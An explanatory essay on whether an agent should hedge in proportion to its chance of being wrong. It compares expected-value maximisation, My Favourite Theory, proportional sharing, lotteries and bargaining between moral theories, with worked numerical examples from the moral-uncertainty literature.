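# Acting under self-doubt: whether an agent should hedge in proportion to the chance that it is wrong

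## What it means to hedge against one's own mistakes

An agent hedges against its own mistakes when it picks an action whose results it could tolerate under several rival views, rather than the action that looks best under one of them. The agent may be a person, a charity, a government or a computer program. The action it picks this way is seldom the one that would have turned out best.

The question of how much to hedge dates back at least to the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenist theologians of that period held that a person should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Interest revived towards the end of the twentieth century. Kaczmarek, Lloyd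 and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, report that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars by something like a rule of dividing them in proportion to their confidence in rival moral outlooks. That practice rests on the contestable claim that an agent with a 40% chance of being wrong should commit 40% of its resources to the possibility that it is wrong.

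### Credence, expected value, regret

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to a claim. Suppose a walker has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. Taking an umbrella has a value of 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has a value of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. These numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. An action's expected value is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will result. Leaving the umbrella therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, against 5 for taking it. Argmax is the rule of always taking the action with the highest estimated value, so a walker who follows it takes the umbrella.

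Regret is the gap between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded. The walker who carries an umbrella in sunshine gets 5 when 10 was available, a regret of 5. The walker who leaves it behind and gets soaked also has a regret of 5. Someone who only wants to minimize the largest possible regret therefore has no reason to prefer either action, even if the credence in rain rises to 0.9. This rule ignores credences by design. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, presents it for decision makers who do not find it credible to put probabilities on the possibilities.

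A payoff is concave when the gain from each extra unit shrinks as the amount grows. Daniel Bernoulli wrote in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Suppose the value of a fortune is its square root. A man who owns exactly 9,000 ducats has a value of about 95 if he keeps them and an expected value of about 71 if he buys the ticket. A man with a million ducats does slightly better by buying it. Concavity matters here because it can make spreading a resource the choice with the highest expected payoff, without a separate principle of caution.

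### What the agent may be wrong about

The most familiar kind of doubt is about facts. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a physician, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure has a value of 100, relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has about 90. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that it is not the best drug.

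An agent can doubt a whole model of the world as well as a single fact. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody knows how to identify the best one, so Manski would have a government treat each credible model as possibly true. Decision theory then assumes that the truth is on the agent's list, so spreading credence over five models offers no protection if a sixth is correct.

An agent can know all the facts and still be uncertain about values. A donor, for example, may know exactly what a dollar buys at two charities but not which purchase matters more. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives several reasons to take this uncertainty seriously. Intelligent, reflective people still disagree about ethics, and practices such as slavery and infant exposure were once widely accepted. People are also overconfident on questions where researchers can check their answers.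 When they give ranges that they are 90% sure contain some quantity, the ranges miss it far more than 10% of the time. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, expresses uncertainty about ethics as "moral credences" in rival theories and argues that these credences should change with the context.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd points to a difference between facts and values that affects how an agent should hedge. Luck on die rolls averages out over many throws, whereas a mistaken moral theory is mistaken in every choice of the same type. The point is sound, but some factual errors persist too, since a mistaken climate model stays mistaken however often a government consults it.

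Doubt about one's own reasoning is stranger because it concerns the process that produced the credences. In the standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her instrument readings support either "enough" or "not enough" to degree 0.99. She does the calculation and concludes that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs pilots' judgment without their feeling it, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. If Aisha treats herself as a typical pilot, her credence in having enough fuel drops to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

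Philosophers disagree about whether she should make that adjustment, since her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. If she does make it, her credence already reflects the doubt and, given any sensible values, argmax will keep her from heading out over the Pacific, so hedging further would count the same doubt twice.

An agent who doubts her own reasoning can do more than lower her credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who diagnoses an embolism and then learns that she has not slept for 36 hours. A rational doctor reduces her confidence somewhat and also rechecks her work or asks a colleague. Both kinds of check improve the reasoning itself, which makes them different from betting on its result.

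### Four acts that share a name

An agent can divide a resource among the views. It can randomise, using a weighted draw to pick one view to follow for the whole choice; a policy that picks actions at random with set probabilities is called a mixed policy. It can compromise by choosing a single option that does tolerably well on every view, as Jill does with drug A. Or it can do less of whatever looks best.

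Dividing and randomising are easy to confuse because 60 and 40 can be either shares of a budget or odds in a lottery. A donor who divides the budget is certain to fund both charities, while a donor who draws lots gives the whole budget to one. Lloyd describes one situation in which the two methods converge. If a separate draw decides where each small unit of the budget goes, the charities' shares of the total approach the donor's credences as the units get smaller.

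An agent can also hedge without using credences to set the shares. Manski considers a planner who assigns patients to treatments A and B and knows only bounds on how well each one works. Suppose A helps between 40% and 70% of patients, and B between 30% and 90%. Giving everyone A could turn out 50 points worse than giving everyone B (90 − 40). Giving everyone B could turn out 40 points worse than giving everyone A (70 − 30). The policy with the smallest maximum regret sends 50/(50 + 40) of the patients, about 56%, to treatment B.

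Scaling down an action reduces risk only where doing nothing is safe. Moderate cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions, for example, cost less than aggressive cuts, but they also allow more warming and so more potential damage.

### The budget case

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who is torn between two moral theories. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming distant children counts for five times as much as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory with the ratio reversed. Treat her budget as 100 units and let *d* be the number of units that go to deworming. Her gift then scores 5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d* on the first theory and *d* + 5(100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d* on the second. The expected value is

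0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

Each unit that Jane moves to deworming adds 0.8 to the expected value, so argmax sends all 100 units there, for an expected value of 340. Proportional sharing, which gives each view a share equal to one's credence in it, puts 60 units into deworming and has an expected value of 308. The split lowers the expected value by 32 points, but it protects Jane if the second theory is true, because her gift then scores 260 instead of 100.

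The two policies also respond very differently to a small change in credence. If Jane's credence in the first theory slips from 0.51 to 0.49, argmax has her move her entire budget from deworming to soup kitchens, while proportional sharing has her move only 2% of it. A defender of argmax can correctly reply that the two options have nearly the same expected value when the credences are that close, but the switch still takes the whole budget from one cause and gives it to the other.

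Under the straight-line scores, Jane does best by giving everything to one charity. With concave payoffs, the best division could fall anywhere. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that it would match her credences if the returns to each charity diminished at exactly the right rate, but they regard such a match as a coincidence.

### The three-option case

Lloyd gives a numerical case with the same structure as Jill's, but with moral theories in place of drugs. The agent has a credence of 0.51 in the first theory and 0.49 in the second. The table adds the largest regret for each option and a lottery that picks A with probability 0.51 and C with probability 0.49. The lottery's scores and regret are averages over the draw.

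| Choice | First theory (0.51) | Second theory (0.49) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 | 20 |
| Lottery over A and C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.004 | 10.2 |

The rule that put Jane's whole budget on one charity, maximising expected value, chooses the compromise here. Option B gives up a single point on either theory and avoids a possible loss of 20. An agent that followed its more probable theory would choose A and accept a 49% chance of a terrible result. "Acting on one's best estimate" can therefore mean either following the likeliest view or maximising the average over all views. These gave the same answer for Jane's budget, but they differ here. B remains the best choice until the credence in one of the theories passes 0.95. The right amount of hedging therefore stays complete over a wide range of credences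 and then drops to zero, instead of changing smoothly with the agent's doubt.

The lottery does worse than both A and B. Its expected value is 0.51 × 0.2 + 0.49 × (−0.2) = 0.004, because the draw fits the true theory only about half the time and produces the terrible option the other half. "Hedge" and "mix" are opposite pieces of advice, because an agent that hedges takes B, while one that mixes in proportion to its credences always ends up with A or C.

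Dividing resources between theories can fail in the same way. In Lloyd's divisible version of the case, the agent has 100 units to spend and equal credence in the two theories. Spending 50 units on the best option under each theory scores 0 on both theories, because the purchases cancel each other out. Spending all 100 on the compromise option scores 900 on both.

Moral philosophers use "hedging" in a special sense that can mislead here. For Tarsney, an agent hedges when it weighs both the probability of each moral theory and the strength of that theory's reasons. It usually does so by maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is expected value with moral theories in place of states of the world. An agent following this rule chooses B in the three-option case, but Jane, following the same rule, would put everything into deworming, which few investors would call hedging. Both calculations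 also assume that one can score rival moral theories on a common scale. Kaczmarek and colleagues grant this only for the sake of argument, and Lloyd denies it.

### The rival positions

Maximisers hold that an agent should put all its doubts into its credences and then take the action with the highest expected value, whether or not that action looks cautious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Supporters of "My Favourite Theory" say the agent should act on the single moral theory it finds most probable. Defenders of proportional sharing give each view resources or influence equal to the agent's credence in it, and some of them use bargaining between the views where a literal split would be foolish. Advocates of lotteries choose by a draw with odds equal to the credences.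 People who distrust the credences themselves prefer to guard against the worst case or the largest regret, or to take a smaller step. Others distrust the search for the highest estimate, and would limit how hard the agent optimises or have it hand the decision back to someone else. Externalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decisions calls them, hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on its beliefs about the facts, so its doubts about morality give it no reason to hedge.

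## The case for choosing the action with the highest expected value

Maximisers accept that agents are often wrong, but they hold that an agent whose credences already reflect this needs no further caution. On their view, an agent that is 60% sure of something should not go 60% of the way towards acting on it, or act on it 60% of the time. The position rests partly on a proof and partly on an analogy between facts and values. Critics have mostly challenged the analogy.

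### Why a mixture never beats the best single action

Suppose an agent follows a mixed policy that picks action *i* with probability *rᵢ*. The agent has credence *p*(*s*) that the world is in state *s*, where action *i* would have the value *U*(*i*, *s*). The expected value of the mixed policy is

Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σᵢ *rᵢ* *U*(*i*, *s*) = Σᵢ *rᵢ* Σₛ *p*(*s*) *U*(*i*, *s*) = Σᵢ *rᵢ* EV(*i*),

where EV(*i*) is the expected value of taking action *i* for certain. The left-hand side averages over the draw within each state of the world. Changing the order of the sums turns it into a weighted average of the actions' own expected values, and a weighted average cannot be higher than the highest number in it. So some unmixed action is always at least as good as any mixture. A mixture does equally well only when every action it might pick ties for best. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, calls this the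 Bayesian argument against randomisation, after the school of decision theorists who represent all uncertainty as probabilities.

Hedging in proportion to the chance of being wrong lowers accuracy in a simple guessing game. Suppose a light comes on red in 70% of trials and green in the rest, in no pattern. An observer who guesses red with probability *q* is right with probability 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This increases with *q*, so the best strategy is to always guess red, which scores 0.70. Probability matching, which here means guessing red 70% of the time, scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The observer who always guesses red knows she will be wrong in 30% of trials, but she can't tell which ones, so switching some guesses to green would lose more right answers than it gained.

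In guessing tasks of this kind, which psychologists have run since the 1930s, many participants nevertheless guess each outcome about as often as it occurs. Economists see a related habit when they offer people two lotteries and a mixture of the two. Expected utility theory, the rule of maximising expected value as measured by the agent's own preferences, rules out a strict preference for the mixture, but Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, notes that recent experiments find that choosing mixtures is widespread. He considers whether people really like mixtures, have firm preferences but choose noisily, or are unsure what they prefer. Fewer than 15% of his observations fit a real taste for mixing. Choosing between lotteries differs from guessing lights, but the result is a reason not to treat the fact that people mix as evidence that mixing serves their aims.

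The proof needs some assumptions, which Icard spells out. The state of the world must not depend on how the agent chooses, as it would if an opponent learned the agent's odds before moving. The agent must have credences over the states and enough memory to carry out the best plan that doesn't involve randomizing. The proof also takes the estimated values as given, so it doesn't address errors in them.

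It also assumes that the agent cares only about the average result. If the agent instead minimises some measure of risk, whether it can do better by choosing at random depends on the measure. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty*, show that when the probabilities are known, choosing at random gives no advantage if two conditions hold. Any blend of two permitted decisions must also be permitted, as it is with a divisible budget, and the risk of a blend must never exceed the average risk of the two decisions in it.

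### Extending the rule from facts to values

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) applies the same rule to an agent that doubts its values. Each moral theory gives an action a degree of choiceworthiness, which is how strongly the theory favours the action, all things considered. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the agent multiplies each theory's figure by its credence in that theory, adds up the products for each action and takes the action with the largest total.

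*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She has 0.4 credence in an impartial theory, on which a gift to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and a gift to her family scores 10. She has 0.6 credence in a theory of special obligations, on which the charity scores 40 and her family 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and her family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. She should therefore give to the charity, even though she thinks her family probably has the better claim.

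Under My Favourite Theory she would give to her family, because she finds the theory of special obligations most probable. The rule is simple and never requires her to compare scores from different theories. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, object that its advice depends on how one counts theories. They imagine Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism (the view that one should produce the greatest total wellbeing) and 40% in a view that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill the one. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The view that forbids the killing is now her favourite, so she should not kill, although she has learned nothing that bears on the case.

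Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, answer that two theories count as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. This removes the arbitrariness but can divide the agent's credence among many theories, each with a small share. MacAskill and Ord describe Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off deserve extra weight but cannot say exactly how much. Her 98% is split among 98 theories with 1% each. The remaining 2% is in utilitarianism, so that is her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when her action is wrong according to all 98 others.

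An agent could avoid counting theories by asking which option is most likely to be right. MacAskill and Ord show that an agent who follows this policy can trade itself into a worse position. Their example is Ursula, who begins with option A:

| Theory (credence) | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (33%) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Theory 2 (33%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
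| Theory 3 (34%) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

She accepts B in place of A because B is better on two of the three theories. For the same reason, she then swaps B for C and C for A′, which leaves her with an option that is worse than A on every theory she takes seriously. If the figures are amounts and not just rankings, an agent who maximises the expected score keeps A, which has an expected score of 3.00 against 2.68 for B.

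These cases count against the rivals. The positive argument for maximising expected value is that an agent should handle doubt in the same way whatever the doubt is about. Nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections. Moral truths may hold necessarily, but that does not call for a different rule, because mathematical truths hold necessarily too. MacAskill and Ord point out that a person who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is 7. They also imagine a diner who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two doubts called for different rules, she might have to find out which one she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

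MacAskill and Ord claim that whatever rule is right for doubts about facts is also right for doubts about values. For simplicity, they assume that the rule is to maximize expected value, but they would accept a more risk-averse rule for morality if it turned out to be correct for everything else.

### How much hedging the rule already contains

The rule is at its least cautious in the budget case from the previous section, where Jane's expected value, 260 + 0.8*d*, is highest when all 100 units go to deworming. Each unit spent there has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 at the soup kitchens. Giving everything to deworming scores 340, while the 60:40 division scores 308. A lottery that gives the whole budget to deworming with probability 0.6, and otherwise to the soup kitchens, also scores 0.6 × 340 + 0.4 × 260 = 308. When scores rise in a straight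 line with spending, dividing the budget loses as much expected value as randomising, because both average the best action with an inferior one. Jane may feel that a very poor result on the second theory would be worse than the scores suggest. A maximiser would reply that, if so, the scores are wrong and she should correct them before choosing.

When a good compromise is available, the same rule chooses the cautious option, as the three-option case showed. MacAskill and Ord give a medical example that involves moral doubt. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would keep her alive at a welfare of 50, while giving it to Charlotte would restore her to 100. Giving each of them half would leave both at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts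 as much as a human's.

| Choice | Chimpanzees count for nothing (0.5) | Chimpanzees count fully (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting has by far the highest expected value. It is also certain to be slightly wrong, because another option is better according to each theory. An agent who always chooses the best option according to one of the theories can therefore never split.

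The rule also makes an agent hedge by weighing what is at stake on each view. Suppose an agent gives a 51% chance to the view that doing harm is no worse than failing to prevent it, and 49% to the view that it is worse. The agent could seriously harm many people to spare another group a slightly greater harm. Doing so would be a small improvement on the first view but a grave wrong on the second. Refraining therefore has the higher expected value, so the agent acts on the view it thinks is probably false. Jane would do the same if, on her second theory, a dollar for soup kitchens were worth nine times a dollar for deworming, instead of five times. Her expected value would then be 420 − 0.8*d*, and she would give the whole budget to soup kitchens even though her credence in that theory is only 0.4.

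A credence much smaller than that can be decisive. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give a large part of their income to the very poor. MacAskill and Ord put the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life at about $3,400. On common-sense morality, it would be wrong to let a child drown to save that sum. They think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of a rescue. Giving would then matter at least ten times as much if Singer is right as keeping the money would if he is wrong, so a person with 10% credence in his view should give. The intuition weakens when the chance falls to one in a hundred, so someone with less than 1% credence might be allowed to keep the money. They call the estimate very rough, but it shows how far maximizing expected value is from hedging in proportion to credence, since a 10% credence settles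 the whole decision.

### Whether moral theories share a scale

These sums add one theory's scores to another's, and many philosophers doubt that this makes sense. A theory that ranks gambles consistently fixes the ratios between differences in its own scores. If getting option B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, then the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. But the ranking doesn't fix the size of the unit, since doubling every score changes no preference.

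Expected value can send Jane's whole budget to either cause, depending on a choice of unit that neither of her theories settles. The first theory, to which she gives 60% credence, values deworming five times as much per dollar as soup kitchens. The second, to which she gives 40%, reverses that ratio. If both theories value soup kitchens at 1 point per dollar, deworming is worth 5 points on the first theory and 0.2 on the second. Its expected value is then 3.08 points against 1, so the budget goes to deworming. If both theories instead value deworming at 1 point per dollar, soup kitchens are worth 0.2 points on the first and 5 on the second. Their expected value is then 2.12 points against 1, so the budget goes to soup kitchens.

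Even when two theories share a natural unit, using it to compare them can give strange results. Brian Hedden, a critic of the approach, compares a theory that values total happiness with one that values average happiness. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one person's present happiness is the unit on both theories, the total rises by 6 billion units while the average falls by half a unit. The stakes differ by a factor of 12 billion, so an agent maximizing expected value must adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view.

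MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show only that some comparisons fail. Other comparisons look obvious. If animals have rights as humans do, killing them is a much worse wrong than if they do not, and anyone who agrees with that sentence has compared two moral views. The comparison works because the views differ on only one question, and their agreement on the rest supplies a common unit. MacAskill and Ord give the artificial example of two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts everyone's wellbeing and one that counts everyone's except Richard Nixon's. A sceptic can answer that people who seem to compare amounts are only comparing ranks, so that "an abomination" means something low on a person's list of acts. But then it would make no sense to give up a small benefit to avoid a small chance of a grave wrong, which seems perfectly sensible.

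That reply works for comparisons between closely related theories, but it helps less with theories that have different foundations. Jane's case shows that even two views about a single question can fail to determine a common unit. MacAskill and Ord concede that they find no existing account of such comparisons completely plausible. Tarsney would look for the common unit in the content of the theories, including the claims that explain their value judgments, not just in the numbers.

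When theories cannot be compared, MacAskill and colleagues fall back on voting methods. For theories that only rank options, they use the Borda rule, which gives an option points for its place in each ranking. For theories that give amounts on unrelated scales, they use variance voting, which rescales the scores so that they are equally spread out on every theory. The agent then maximises the expected score as before. This gives an answer but discards information about stakes, and using that information was a large part of the rule's appeal. If variance voting is applied to the lottery winner's two options alone, the gap between them becomes the same size on both theories. She therefore follows the more probable theory and gives to her family, as she would under My Favourite Theory.

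In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) offers a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of rules. He attributes their failure to the false assumption that comparisons between moral theories are meaningful. His argument concerns agents who are uncertain about both facts and morality, and it depends on their uncertainty about how risk-averse morality requires them to be.

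A hypothetical rescue shows why doubt about how cautious to be is hard to act on. An agent can save 36 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 100 or none. On a risk-neutral view, the value of a rescue is the number of people saved, so the certain rescue scores 36 and the gamble 50. On a cautious view, the value is the square root of that number, so they score 6 and 5. The agent has 0.6 credence in the cautious view and 0.4 in the risk-neutral one. If the two views agree on the value of saving one person, the gamble wins by 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If they agree on the value of saving 100 people instead, the cautious scores become 60 and 50, and the certain rescue wins by 0.6 × 10 = 6 to 0.4 × 14 = 5.6. The two views rank every certain outcome identically, but that doesn't determine a common unit for comparing their scores.

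MacAskill and colleagues answer Nissan-Rozen's counterexample by rejecting a premise that he calls Standard Dominance. Dominance principles favour an option that is at least as good as its rival however some open question turns out, and better in some cases. MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone who is truly unsure how risk-averse to be should not find his version plausible, and without it the counterexample fails. The reply is legitimate but creates a difficulty, because their side also relies on dominance. MacAskill and Ord motivate the whole subject with a diner who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally and suspects that animals might matter. Risotto is better on some theories and worse on none, so she should order it. Maximisers who use dominance between theories but deny Standard Dominance need to explain the difference.

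### Putting the agent's desires in place of the theory's scores

Makins traces these difficulties to the fact that expected choiceworthiness takes its values directly from the moral theories, whereas decision theory normally starts from the agent's preferences. He proposes that the agent ask how much it would want each option if a given theory were true, weight those answers by its credence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest total.

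The answers all measure the strength of one agent's desires, so they share a scale. An agent can also give them for a theory without numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, and it need not care about an option as intensely as a theory's own scores would imply. Suppose the lottery winner, imagining the impartial theory to be true, would want the malaria donation with a strength of 35 and the family gift with a strength of 10, and her other figures stay the same. The donation now comes to 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 40 = 38 and the family gift to 40, so the impartial theory's huge numbers no longer determine her choice.

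The decision theorist Richard Bradley denies that one can compare a desire held under one supposition with a desire held under another. Makins answers with Bradley's own example of a person who finds the beach desirable if the day is sunny but not if it is rainy. A second objection comes from motivational internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. If accepting a high-stakes theory meant wanting what it favours above everything else, that theory would again swamp the others. Makins accepts this for the strong version of internalism, on which moral motives override all others. On the weaker version, a moral judgment supplies some motive, but not one in proportion to the theory's stakes.

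Makins's proposal solves the problem of scale by changing the question. An agent who barely cares about morality can follow it perfectly and ignore almost any moral risk. Makins acknowledges this, and says that others may criticise such an agent morally but that she is not choosing badly by the standard of fitting means to ends. This is a reasonable account of rational choice, but it doesn't help someone who asks how much weight she ought to give a doubtful moral theory.

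### When a tiny credence takes over

Maximizing expected value puts no limit on how much the stakes can count, so a minute credence in an enormous value can settle what an agent should do. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie scores +9.9, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If lying scores minus infinity on the absolutist theory, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and Doug must let ten people die because of a theory he thinks is almost certainly false.

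The philosopher Jacob Ross suggests that Doug might accept this conclusion, or else that he should never have given such a theory any ordinary credence. MacAskill and Ord reject both suggestions. If Doug had zero credence in the theory, no evidence could ever change his mind, and they can imagine evidence that should. Accepting the conclusion does not produce a usable rule either, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten die. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected value is undefined.

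They offer two partial remedies. One is to treat absolutism as a theory that ranks acts without measuring how much better one is than another, and to use the Borda rule, under which Doug should lie. The other is to choose a different common unit. The infinity arose from assuming that both theories give a life the same value. If both instead count a lie as bad by 1 point, then saving lives matters on the absolutist theory only for breaking ties, while on utilitarianism the lie brings a net gain of 99 points. Doug should then lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.01%. This remedy relies on the freedom to choose the common unit, and critics object to the whole approach because that choice is so open.

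Their main reply is that factual doubt raises the same problem. A person should have some credence, however small, that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves the problem for factual doubt will probably solve it for moral doubt as well. This is a good defence of treating the two kinds of doubt alike, but a weak defence of maximising expected value, since it extends the difficulty to every decision an agent makes.

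The difficulty also arises without infinities. All the numbers in Hedden's population example are finite, and the total view assigns amounts of value, so there is no reason to treat it as a mere ranking. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who have studied the case in depth, are inclined to accept that the total view should dominate. The standard alternative is to cap how much value anything can have. MacAskill and colleagues report that a cap also has severe problems, because it makes what an agent should do now depend on how much value the past contains, and it implies bizarre choices for an agent close to the cap.

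## The case for dividing resources in proportion to credence

Proportional sharing is one way to prevent a tiny credence in a theory from determining an agent's whole decision. An agent with 1% credence in a theory allocates 1% of its resources according to that theory, however much is at stake on it. Kaczmarek and colleagues suspect that many people would split Jane's budget 60:40 between deworming and soup kitchens, as this rule requires. They think the split is most attractive when the two causes neither help nor hinder each other.

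Taken literally, the rule does not apply to choices that an agent cannot divide, and it wastes money when the two parts of a budget fund efforts that cancel each other out. Its defenders therefore treat the proportional split as a starting position for bargaining, and the final split can be far from 60:40.

### Moral theories with property rights

In Lloyd's property rights theory, the agent imagines that each moral theory has a representative who is certain it is true. Each representative owns a share of the agent's money and time equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares, trade them or sign contracts about their future use, and the agent should do whatever their separate decisions add up to. The "moral marketplace" of Kaczmarek and colleagues works the same way but uses a different method to choose among possible deals.

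Lloyd takes the idea from economics, where markets let people with incompatible wishes share scarce goods. He argues that many moral dilemmas also arise from scarcity. A surgeon torn between utilitarianism and a theory that forbids killing might wonder whether to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. If the supply of organs were unlimited, neither theory would give her any reason to kill the patient.

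If no deal would benefit both representatives, they each spend their own share, which gives Jane her 60:40 split. But if they trade, an agent may end up dividing neither her time nor her money in proportion to her credences. Lloyd gives the example of Kathleen, who is unsure whether the world most needs climate research by people like her or donations to global health. The climate representative can use money to buy some of the global health representative's working hours. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence in that theory would suggest, and gives all the money she can spare to global health.

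A trade like this can raise a plan's score on every theory at once. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories, with 100 units to spend today and 100 next year. On each theory, the best product is worth 10 points a unit, the other theory's best product is worth 1, and a third product is worth 2. The first theory's best product is on sale only today, the second's is on sale only next year, and the third product is on sale both times. If each theory's representative spends 50 units each time on the best product available, the plan scores 750 on both theories. If the first representative instead controls the whole budget today and the second controls it next year, the plan scores 1,100 on both.

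The agent might change its mind before the second representative receives what it was promised. Lloyd thinks the agent should then do whatever the representatives would have agreed to if it had always had its present credences and evidence, so a theory the agent has abandoned loses its claim. This seems right, because nobody should have to act on beliefs they no longer hold. But the representatives in Lloyd's model bargain believing that every contract will be kept, and an agent who follows his advice will sometimes break one.

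The representatives' certainty also affects how much the agent would give up to learn more about ethics. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an early version of the marketplace theory, Plant (2022) worries that they would quarrel about it. If an agent with credences of 40% and 60% expects further study to leave them at 50% each, one representative gains from the study and the other loses. But an agent who can predict where its credences will end up should move them there now, so the example is not a fair test. Lloyd instead imagines an infallible oracle. Without it, the representatives would settle on a compromise worth 900 on both theories, while getting their own way would be worth 1,000. Each is sure that the oracle will take their side, so each would give up as much as 100 points to consult it. A maximiser would give up the same amount, although the representatives' agreement depends on one of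 them being wrong.

When one theory is very demanding, proportional sharing requires much less of an agent than maximising expected value. In the previous section, a 10% credence in Peter Singer's view was enough for maximising expected value to require large gifts to the poor. On Plant's approach, someone with that credence gives away about 10% of their resources, or perhaps a little more. Kaczmarek and colleagues would also permit the person to give everything, because the representative of common-sense morality does not object to generosity.

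### Why values might need a different rule from facts

Hardly anyone defends proportional sharing for doubts about facts. When red comes up 70% of the time, an observer who guesses red 70% of the time does worse than one who always guesses red. Investors show a similar habit when they divide their savings. Those offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while similar investors offered four share funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into shares. Lloyd accepts that these investors are probably making a mistake, but reports that his intuition in favour of splitting between moral theories survives reflection far better than any such intuition about facts. That is weak evidence by itself, so the case depends on whether doubts about values differ from doubts about facts.

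Kaczmarek and colleagues stress that moral theories may share no common scale of value, and Lloyd stresses that repeated moral errors do not average out. Both points weaken the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty that maximisers rely on. Neither shows that each theory's share of resources should equal the agent's credence in it, since giving every plausible theory an equal share would also require no common scale.

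Lloyd also argues that the analogy between moral and factual doubt leads to a regress. Moral theories differ on how cautious people should be when they are unsure of the facts. Suppose an agent is torn between a risk-neutral theory and a cautious one, and believes that both kinds of doubt call for the same treatment. The agent must then be unsure how cautiously to treat its moral doubts. That is a new moral doubt, which the agent must also be unsure how cautiously to treat, and so on without end. An agent who rejects the analogy can stop at the first step by adopting proportional sharing with complete confidence, but few people could be that confident in a disputed philosophical theory. Plant admits that an agent's credence will still be divided among bargaining, maximising and My Favourite Theory, and he is not sure that bargaining helps with the regress.

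A more constructive argument compares the agent to a group. William MacAskill, though a leading defender of maximising, has described moral uncertainty as a search for the best compromise between theories, much as a society looks for the best compromise between people. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this a better model than a search for the best gamble. People who disagree often bargain, and in a fair bargain nobody gets everything just by caring more intensely than the others.

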